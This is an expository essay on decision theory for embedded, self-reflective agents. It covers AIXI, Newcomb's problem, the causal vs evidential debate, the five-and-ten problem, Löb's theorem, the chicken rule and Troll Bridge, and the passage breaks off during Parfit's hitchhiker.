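# Newcomb-like problems and self-evaluation: how reflective, embedded agents differ from idealised maximisers

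## What does an idealised maximiser assume?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the usual method, the agent scores every option and takes the one with the highest score. The score is normally the option's expected utility, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

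The recipe works well for an agent that is separate from what it is choosing about, as a person at a slot machine nearly is. It works less well for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Somebody may have predicted such an agent's choice, or a copy of it may face the same choice, and the agent can think about its own thinking and change how it plans. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money that philosophers have argued over since 1969. Problems with the same structure are called "Newcomb-like": something in the world depends on a prediction, copy or model of how the agent chooses.

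### Argmax and AIXI

Mathematicians write the second step of the recipe as

$$\underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; f(a)$$

where A is the set of available actions and f is the function that scores them. Plain "max" returns the top score, and argmax returns the option that earned it. If f gives 3 to the left-hand road and 5 to the right-hand road, the max is 5 and the argmax is "right". Whatever process supplies f is the agent's evaluator. An idealised maximiser is an agent that runs every possible plan past its evaluator, with no limit on computation, and carries out the winner. Most optimisation is some variant of this, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe in their survey of the ways it breaks down.

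The notation assumes that f has a value for every action in A, including the ones the agent will not take. This assumption is unproblematic in chess, because the rules fix the position that follows any legal move.

The fullest specimen of an idealised maximiser is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle it sends out an action and gets back an observation and a reward, which is just a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line. It is easier to follow in three pieces, with x for the observation and reward of a cycle taken together, and bold letters for whole sequences from the first cycle to the last:

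$$W = \sum_{q:\,U(q,\mathbf{a})=\mathbf{x}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$R = \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t$$

$$\text{action now} = \underset{a_k}{\arg\max} \sum_{x_k}\; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots\; \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} W R$$

W weighs a possible future, R is what that future pays, and the last line uses both to choose.

- The letter q stands for a program, and each program is one hypothesis about how the world works. U is a universal computer that runs it. Given the whole sequence of actions as input, the program prints a sequence of observations and rewards. The condition under the sum in W keeps only those programs whose output agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and with the future it is currently considering.
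- The symbol ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and the program's weight is 2 to the power of minus that length. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds count for more. This is Ockham's razor turned into arithmetic.
- R adds up the rewards from the present cycle, k, to the last cycle of the agent's life, m.
- The sums and maxima in the last line alternate because time does. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the agent's best reply to it. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it assumes a hostile opponent where AIXI takes an average.
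- The arg max in front of them returns the action to take now.

Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the short program is true and 0 otherwise, while action B earns 3 if the long program is true and 0 otherwise. A scores 1/8, or 0.125, and B scores 3/32, about 0.094, so AIXI takes A. If B's reward were 5 instead of 3, B would score about 0.156, and AIXI would take B even though the long program is less likely to be true.

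Hutter calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, still treats it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The report calls AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent beats it on average over all computable environments, using the weights above. Another agent may still beat it in a particular environment.

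Nobody can run AIXI, though, because it is only "limit-computable". A program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but there is no general way to know when the guesses have settled. Cut-down approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

The formula separates the agent from its environment, since the actions enter every program q as input and no program produces them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. Its policy, meaning its rule for turning histories into actions, stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter mention the usual comparison with a person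 playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. AIXI is also uncomputable, while its hypotheses are all computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, none of them contains AIXI itself.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant call the video-game player Alexei and compare him with Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she acts on. They describe Alexei as a dualistic agent and Emmy as an embedded one, and list four differences between the two.

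Emmy has no clean input and output channels. Alexei affects the game only through the controller, but Emmy's world may contain a second robot running her code, in which case it is unclear whether her decision moves one body or two.

Emmy is also smaller than the world she is part of, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Alexei, by contrast, can consider every possible game and rule out those that don't match what he sees on the screen, which is how AIXI learns. The standard guarantees for this kind of learning assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, an assumption that fails for Emmy.

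Emmy can also reason about herself and improve herself, whereas Alexei only needs to optimise the game and can leave his own brain alone. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her environment, and she might work out what it will be before she has finished choosing. A large part of the survey is about what it means to compare that action with alternatives that never happen.

Lastly, she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Other things can damage or alter those parts, and a process she starts to solve a subproblem may end up pursuing that subproblem at her expense.

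Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as four separate topics, and they do overlap. For example, a world much bigger than the agent can contain copies of it, and an agent with copies no longer has clean input and output channels. Argmax needs a function from actions to outcomes. Alexei has one, but Emmy has only an environment that includes her.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists encountered part of this problem long before anyone wrote about embedded agents. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) presents a puzzle that Nozick credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already studied the agent and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the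 agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this, and the predictor can no longer change anything.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, but nearly everyone who takes only one box leaves with $1 million.

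Two theories disagree about the puzzle. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The choice cannot affect a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty, so the probability f that the box is full is the same whichever act the agent considers. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the expected value of taking one box as $1,000,000f and of taking both as $1,000,000f + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of f, so a CDT agent takes both.

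Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Choosing one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw one box. Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both kinds of chooser. Then

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU(\text{both boxes}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000\,p = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

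Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. At 95 per cent accuracy, the expected payoff is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. Wolfgang Schwarz works through this example, in pounds, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

The puzzle therefore works even with a predictor barely better than chance, provided the large prize is much bigger than the small one. An EDT agent leaves the transparent box behind when the predictor's accuracy exceeds one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With $100,000 in the transparent box, this threshold rises to 0.55. If the two prizes are equal, even a perfect predictor gives the agent no reason to leave the transparent box behind.

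Each camp thinks the other has made an elementary mistake. Schwarz illustrates the dispute with a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when it depends on what she does. The argument for two boxes has the same form, but the camps disagree about what "depends" means. Defenders of EDT say the contents of the box depend on the choice in the only sense that matters, since learning the choice changes the odds. Defenders of CDT say the dependence must be causal, and the choice has no causal influence on the contents.

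The main argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the million was already in the box before the one-boxer chose. Schwarz remarks that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. He also gives a case that is harder for evidential decision theory (EDT), in which a friend who wants the agent to do well can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will advise taking both boxes. An EDT agent knows this in advance and still ignores her advice. It will even pay to stay ignorant. If the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent hands over 100,000, the agent pays, because it would take both boxes once it knew what was inside, and a good predictor would have foreseen that and left the opaque one empty.

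Soares replies to the charge of rewarding irrationality by contrasting Newcomb's problem with an unfair game, such as one in which someone reads an agent's program and pays only those whose program presses the other button. The victim of that game cannot win by choosing differently, whereas anyone can win in Newcomb's problem by taking one box. This seems to answer the charge of unfairness, but it does not answer the argument about the friend. According to Schwarz, the dispute has run for more than fifty years with no consensus in sight. Later proposals, such as functional and updateless decision theory, evaluate the agent's whole way of choosing rather than the single act.

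The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure but involves two players, each of whom knows that the other is an exact copy. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect on its twin, while an EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin is cooperating too.

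Trying to move AIXI inside its world raises the choice between CDT and EDT again. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, which uses a single set of hypotheses to explain the whole history, both actions and observations. When the resulting agent, joint AIXI, considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made the action likely. They classify this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

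The repair makes learning less certain. Wyeth and Hutter proved that even in one of the simplest possible environments, where each reward is a copy of the action just taken, an adversary can pick a sequence of actions that keeps the predictions from ever becoming reliable. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. However, a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

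### How common are Newcomb-like problems?

Soares thinks Newcomb-like problems are everywhere, not just in stories about aliens with brain scanners, so engineers have reason to care about them. He defines a problem as Newcomb-like whenever another agent has even imperfect knowledge of how the chooser makes decisions. He argues that such knowledge is common in ordinary social life. People form impressions of one another within moments, from posture, tone of voice and small facial movements that hardly anyone controls. They then decide whom to hire, trust or let into the house, partly by predicting what the other person will do.

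His worked example is a job interview. A candidate arrives looking confident or shy, and then acts boldly or timidly. A confident-looking candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, either way. A shy-looking one is rejected either way, and acting boldly also gets them laughed at, which costs $10. Once the candidate is in the room, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and is sometimes better. But someone who expects to be timid looks shy on arrival, so a candidate who follows this reasoning doesn't get the job.

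The obvious reply is that reputation explains these cases. A person who cheats today will be distrusted tomorrow, and that is an ordinary causal effect. A CDT agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore value its reputation and behave honourably, without needing a new theory of choice. This accounts for many of the cases, and Soares himself allows that people often get by with habits like honour and fairness that may have developed through repeated dealings. He responds with an example that removes the future consequences. The agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a perfect copy of itself, and every record and memory of the game is then erased. Reputation no longer matters, but the agent still has to decide whether to cooperate. This answers the objection, but only by returning to a science-fiction example.

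A second reply cuts deeper, I think it is fair to say, than the one about reputation: a correlation can have the wrong source.

In Schwarz's medical example, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. In his toy numbers, an EDT agent scores smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its genes. A shy manner might be like the gene. If a lasting trait produces both the manner and the timidity, resolving to be bold doesn't change what the interviewer saw. The interview is a problem for CDT only if a candidate disposed to choose differently would have had a different manner, and that is a question for psychology.

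The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Soares's. Correlations between a choice and other people's expectations of it are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also calls realistic versions of Newcomb's problem plentiful, citing the medical cases and prisoners who think alike. The prisoners need not think exactly alike. With Schwarz's prison terms and a partner who is 80 per cent likely to choose the same way, an EDT agent expects 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 for confessing. Nobody in this exchange has measured how often a CDT agent would lose by its theory in daily life, after accounting for the effects of reputation and fixed traits.

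The case is stronger for software. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that several AI agents may be instances of one base model, and that agents with separate origins may still solve similar tasks in similar ways. Two instances of one program resemble each other because of how their makers built them, and this resemblance can matter even if neither has a reputation.

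### The diamond maximiser

A theorist can also set all of this aside on purpose. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares worked, asked for a formula for an agent that would turn as much of the world as possible into diamond, given an unphysically large but finite computer. He chose diamond because it can be defined exactly. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time, as relativity defines it, that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

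A crisp goal, such as maximising diamond, removes the worry that human values are too complicated to write down, but Yudkowsky's point was that much difficulty remains. The machine is a physical object, so it has to understand that dropping an anvil on its own processor would end its plans. It has to build helpers and stay stable while it reasons about changing itself. If other agents can model it, or if it needs to cooperate with other diamond maximisers, it faces Newcomb-like problems. Even with a vast finite computer, it would be unsure of some mathematical facts, including facts about what its own program will do.

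He then described a simpler "unreflective" version, which removes these difficulties by assumption. The agent runs on a Cartesian hypercomputer, a machine outside the universe with unlimited computation. The universe is causal and contains no Newcomb-like problems. Yudkowsky suggested that this leaves mainly the difficulty he calls ontology identification.

AIXI doesn't need to identify the objects in its world, because its reward arrives as a number with each observation. A diamond maximiser gets no such number, so its evaluator must work out how much diamond a model of the universe contains. That model is whichever program best fits the observations, and it may have no part labelled "carbon atom". It might be written in terms of quantum fields, or of physics that nobody has thought of yet, and the agent must still find the carbon in it. The unreflective version is meant to isolate this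 problem of identification. Its assumptions are reasonable for that purpose, because a solution that fails with infinite computing power and no rivals is unlikely to succeed without them.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people care about. He also proposed a different simplification, a world full of hypercomputers able to answer questions about themselves and one another. This keeps reflection and drops only the limits on computation, whereas the unreflective version removes both. Separating the two is useful because an agent could have unlimited computing power and still be part of its world.

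Dropping these assumptions adds difficulties for argmax, because the agent now lives in the world it is scoring, where others can predict it and it can predict itself. Dropping them may also remove a difficulty that they created. An agent that scores every plan will also score plans that its evaluator happens to overrate, and the highest of many scores tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. The unreflective maximiser cannot avoid such plans because it has no control over how it searches, but an agent that can think about its own planning might.

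## Why can an agent that knows itself take five dollars over ten?

Argmax needs a score for every action, including the ones the agent will never take. A dualistic agent such as Alexei gets those scores without extra work because his game is a function, which has a value even for inputs nobody tries. An embedded agent has to work out what would happen if it did something else, even though it may already know that it won't. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen in circumstances that don't arise, and an action counterfactual is one about the agent's own choice.

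*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the difficulty for an agent that is a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will output only one action, and a full description of the world determines which. To score any other action, the agent has to imagine a deterministic part of the world doing something that it doesn't do.

### Dividing by zero

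The usual way to score an action is to assume it and see what follows. In probability theory this is called conditioning, and the probability of B given A is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

Suppose Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, cares only about the money, and is certain that she will take the five. She then assigns probability 0 to taking the ten, and also to taking it and ending up with $10. Her probability of ending up with $10 given that she takes the ten is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. EDT scores actions using these conditional probabilities, so it has no score for the ten.

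Such certainty is hard to avoid in the standard theory. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ordinary probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a particular program outputs is a logical truth. A Bayesian agent that knows its own source code therefore knows its action before it chooses. Real agents can't see every consequence of what they know, but they may still deduce their own action.

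CDT avoids dividing by the action's probability, so it can evaluate even an action of probability zero. It takes a diagram of causes and effects, cuts the arrows leading into the agent's action, sets the action by hand and traces the results. But the diagram has to show the action as a single node, and a real agent is made of many transistors. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A diagram that omits the transistors may leave out the heat they produce.

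### The five-and-ten problem

A definite but wrong answer is worse than a missing score, which is at least easy to notice. *5 and 10*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an informal version of this problem. The agent reasons that it always picks the larger sum, so if it picked the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum. It concludes that it should pick the $5.

No person would fall for this. Demski and Garrabrant, however, present a program that does something very similar by valid logic. In outline, the program and its world are:

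```
AGENT:
   search, up to a time limit, for proofs of sentences like
      "if AGENT outputs 5, UNIVERSE outputs x;
       if AGENT outputs 10, UNIVERSE outputs y"
   if a proof turns up with x greater than y, output 5
   otherwise, output 10

UNIVERSE:
   output whatever AGENT outputs
```

The values x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and the universe's output is the agent's payoff in dollars. Each program can refer to its own text and the other's through a standard technique called quining. A proof here means a formal derivation in a system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can also describe what programs do.

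One would expect the search to fail, since the ten really does pay more, and the agent to take the ten by default. In fact, given enough time to search, it always takes the five. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □X standing for "X is provable", this is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

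By the theorem, a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because we might expect a sound system to prove it for every P. The theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) approaches this obstacle through agents that reason with probabilities.

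Let P be the sentence "if AGENT outputs 5, then UNIVERSE outputs 5, and if AGENT outputs 10, then UNIVERSE outputs 0". Demski and Garrabrant's proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable, and the agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. It has then found a proof in which the five pays more, so it outputs 5.
3. The universe copies it and outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
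4. The agent does not output 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever the second part says, so the second half of P is true too.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 only describe how two short programs run, and the system can prove all of them.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument is valid. The agent takes the five because it can prove P, and taking the five makes P true. The sensible sentence "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 10" is also provable, but the program acts only on a proof in which taking the five yields more. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. They use "spurious counterfactual" for the same failure in agents that don't rely on proofs, where a false belief that an action would turn out badly persists because the agent never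 takes the action.

With a very short time limit, the agent finds no proof and takes the ten, but if it has long enough to find the proof, it takes the five. Further thought only confirms that the proof is valid, so it doesn't correct the error. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it pays.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program is slightly unfair because it treats the two bills differently. A fairer program would look for any proof of what each bill pays, shortest proofs first, and take the better bill. That program takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with another that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly does, because it bypasses the complicated part. The agent then takes the $5 again.

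Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to make programs that can read each other's code cooperate. In a simple case, each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the sentence would be true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, and they cooperate. The reasoning is circular in the same way as in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to a good outcome.

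### Doubt about one's own action

The obvious repair is to make the agent uncertain about what it will do. It may know its program perfectly, but it can't be sure that its hardware will run the program correctly. If it gives taking the ten any probability above zero, it no longer divides by zero. Joint AIXI, the self-modelling agent that Wyeth and Hutter study, never divides by zero because its prior gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability.

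Even when an agent can score an action, the score can be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. The agent therefore expects terrible results if it goes right, and it goes left for that reason alone, whatever lies to the right.

Suppose, for illustration, that Emmy would take the $10 bill only after a cosmic-ray strike, and that a strike costs her $100 in repairs. Conditional on taking the $10, she expects $10 − $100 = −$90, compared with $5 for taking the $5 bill. This holds however rare cosmic rays are, because conditioning on taking the $10 already assumes that one has struck.

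Soares and Fallenstein conclude that zero probabilities are only part of the problem with conditioning on an action. Conditioning also brings in whatever might cause the agent to take the action, which is often irrelevant to what the action would achieve. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can often still complete the spurious proof by assuming that it does.

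### Random exploration

An agent could instead find out what the ten pays by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action at random with some small probability, epsilon, so after enough similar games it has evidence about every option. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that prevents such predictions, under which the agent does something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

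Forced exploration is dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

Exploration can also give the wrong answer when nothing catastrophic is at stake. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either a superb judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. A theft that comes from a random exploration step may go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. An agent that stole habitually would not be hired. Exploration therefore measures the result of stealing unpredictably, which differs from the result of being the kind of agent that steals. The same problem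 affects any learner whose environment predicts its behaviour.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Another repair gives the agent the rule "if you can prove that you will not do something, do it at once", which researchers call the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. If the agent's logic could prove that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would find the proof and take the ten, so the logic would have proved a falsehood. If the logic is sound, then, no such proof exists. This also rules out the spurious proof, which would show that the agent takes the five and therefore not the ten.

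Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-searching agent with the rule implicitly built in. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first policy that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it could prove that it won't choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, because a false premise implies anything. It would then choose that policy after all. So it never proves that it won't choose a policy, and it picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

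The protection doesn't extend to reasoning about other programs. Take a program that always answers "Low" when the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The system can prove that the program doesn't answer "Medium". From this it can prove that answering "Medium" would lead to an outcome of 3, so the method may rate Medium the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. The rule stops an agent from proving certain things about itself, but it doesn't explain what it means for a fixed program to do otherwise.

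Outside evidence raises a further problem. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose just before choosing and at no other time, so a brain scan can reveal the choice. If the rule covers such evidence, an agent that sees a scan showing "10" has to take the five, but if it covers only formal proofs, the agent can learn its action from the scan and the problem with conditioning recurs.

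### Troll Bridge

The hardest test of the chicken rule is a decision problem called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth +10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Demski goes through several versions in his essay *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat.

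In the logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in the agent's own logic. The agent looks for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. This design copes with the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10 but crosses anyway. Its program would do that only if it had also proved that crossing yields 0 or +10. Its logic would then be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it wades through the stream instead.

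Staying off the bridge is defensible here. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't show that the bridge is safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, which makes it certain of an explosion when it ought to be unsure.

An agent that works with probabilities also refuses to cross, even though it can weigh a tiny risk against a gain of 10. In Demski's version, the agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, unless either action has probability zero, in which case it obeys the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It would then never cross for the expected utility, so any crossing must come from the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's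 theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it becomes certain of this however unlikely it thought an inconsistency was. It would still give up the 10 if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001.

Random exploration doesn't help the agent, because the troll now counts exploration as a dumb reason too, and a modified version of the proof still works. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it proves more. An agent built on one may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and refuse to cross from then on. Demski states this result without giving the proof. Only agents that respect logic get stuck this way. A simple trial-and-error learner that doesn't reason about proofs can get across as long as it starts out optimistic.

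Demski compares the case to Smoking Lesion, a version of the medical example with a lesion in place of the gene. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion, and the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its logic is inconsistent. One reader replied that refusing is perfectly sane, because an agent that crossed would have to have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski answered that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If the player counted "I'd have to be mad to play that" among the consequences, they might avoid a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because they avoid it. This seems right as a rule for evaluating moves, though Demski concedes that it isn't enough by itself to make the agent cross.

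An agent with the chicken rule fails Troll Bridge, but removing the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. Troll Bridge first appeared, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as an objection to a proposal to judge counterfactuals by the length of their proofs.

### Does the puzzle come from the description?

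From outside the problem, it is easy to see that taking the ten pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether this ease explains the whole puzzle. Someone who writes down a decision problem first describes the situation and then supplies an agent, which they can replace if it does badly. They have already divided the world into an agent and an environment where any agent can be put, and this division removes most of the difficulty. An agent inside the problem can't do the same, because it never observes the function that relates its choices to their results. Perhaps, then, there are no correct counterfactuals to find, and people think there are only because of how they set up the problems.

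Demski and Garrabrant accept that counterfactuals may be subjective, but they don't think this explains what intelligent agents do in the real world when they make decisions. People take the $10 without trouble. Asked what would have happened if they had taken the $5, they might give a silly answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but it does no harm because they already have the ten. A formal agent can take the five while holding an equally silly belief about what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum, not because they expect future machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes.

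A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* gives a narrower diagnosis, attributing the five-and-ten problem to the use of the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. A discussion of *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates the difference with a familiar example. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a claim about history that may well be false. The program's mistake is to treat a sentence of the first kind as if it were of the second, but this diagnosis doesn't explain how an agent should arrive at sentences of the second kind.

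### Later proposals

Some proposals change which agent the reasoner imagines choosing. Schwarz asks why agents following functional decision theory (FDT) suppose that their own procedure outputs something it doesn't, which is a mathematical falsehood. They could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible because such agents could exist. Jessica Taylor's "policy-dependent source code", one of the options in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, similarly lets the agent's code vary with its choice, so that no imagined world is contradictory. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* has the agent reason about a copy of itself that makes the other choice. These proposals handle the choice between the two bills, but they work much like the causal theorist's cut in the diagram, and they don't settle what a predictor who had read the original code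 would have expected.

Taylor's other option, counterfactual nonrealism, drops the impossible worlds and keeps only the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. This approach probably needs the chicken rule to preserve that uncertainty, and if so, Troll Bridge is still a problem for it.

Asymptotic decision theory builds the outside view into the agent. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a list of candidate worlds, each a function into which it can plug different agents. The agent discards candidates whose predictions about itself don't match what really happens, then optimises for the remaining candidate that offers the highest payoff. It needs no exploration steps, but the list has to be finite because the agent always acts on the most favourable remaining candidate. Given endless candidates in which a button delivers a different number of electric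 shocks and then pays out forever, it would keep pressing and getting shocked. The writeup also reports an error in an earlier proof that the method does well, and leaves a weaker version as an open conjecture.

Another option is to weaken the logic. Löb's theorem relies on a few general principles, including that if an agent can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself in this way, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the theorem. Without the theorem, the seven-step proof fails in its present form, though the agent still needs some other way to learn what it would get for taking the ten. Demski is wary of making an agent's beliefs follow logic less closely just to get it across the bridge. Making them follow logic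 more closely again would improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions, which suggests that the fault lies elsewhere.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes treating counterfactual beliefs as subjective, like probabilities, and looks for the few rules that rational ones must obey. The weakest rule is that if the agent takes an action, what it expected of that action must match what happens. On this view, an agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still have a high counterfactual expectation for crossing. The Löbian argument then fails at the step from "it can prove that crossing is bad" to "it crosses only for a dumb reason".

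Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can sell it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. That seems to push the agent back to EDT, and EDT agents fail at the bridge. He proposes requiring the two kinds of expectation to agree in real situations while letting them differ inside a hypothetical. For example, an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing might both be +10. In the hypothetical where it has proved that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation drops, but the counterfactual one stays at +10 and the agent crosses. This blocks the Löbian proof, so the two expectations never differ in a real situation. Demski acknowledged that he had no concrete construction with this property, only a list of open questions about how to build one.

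The newest work on self-predicting agents, by Meulemans and colleagues, makes progress on a neighbouring problem. It uses reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. With these, agents can predict themselves and one another consistently, and if the truth is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth. Each agent provably ends up close to a best response to its own beliefs. But the predictions converge on what actually happens, so an agent could keep a false belief about a bill it never takes.

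## If a choice has been predicted, must the agent have committed itself beforehand?

An agent that reliably takes the ten-dollar bill can still do badly when somebody else predicts what it will do. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker story, for example, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city if the traveller will go to a cash machine on arrival and pay for it. The driver can't enforce the deal but is very good at detecting lies. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set the fare at $1,000, count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000, and make the driver 99 per cent accurate.

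Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps the money because paying would cause only a loss. An EDT agent keeps it too, since it already knows it is safe and learning that it had paid could only be bad news. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

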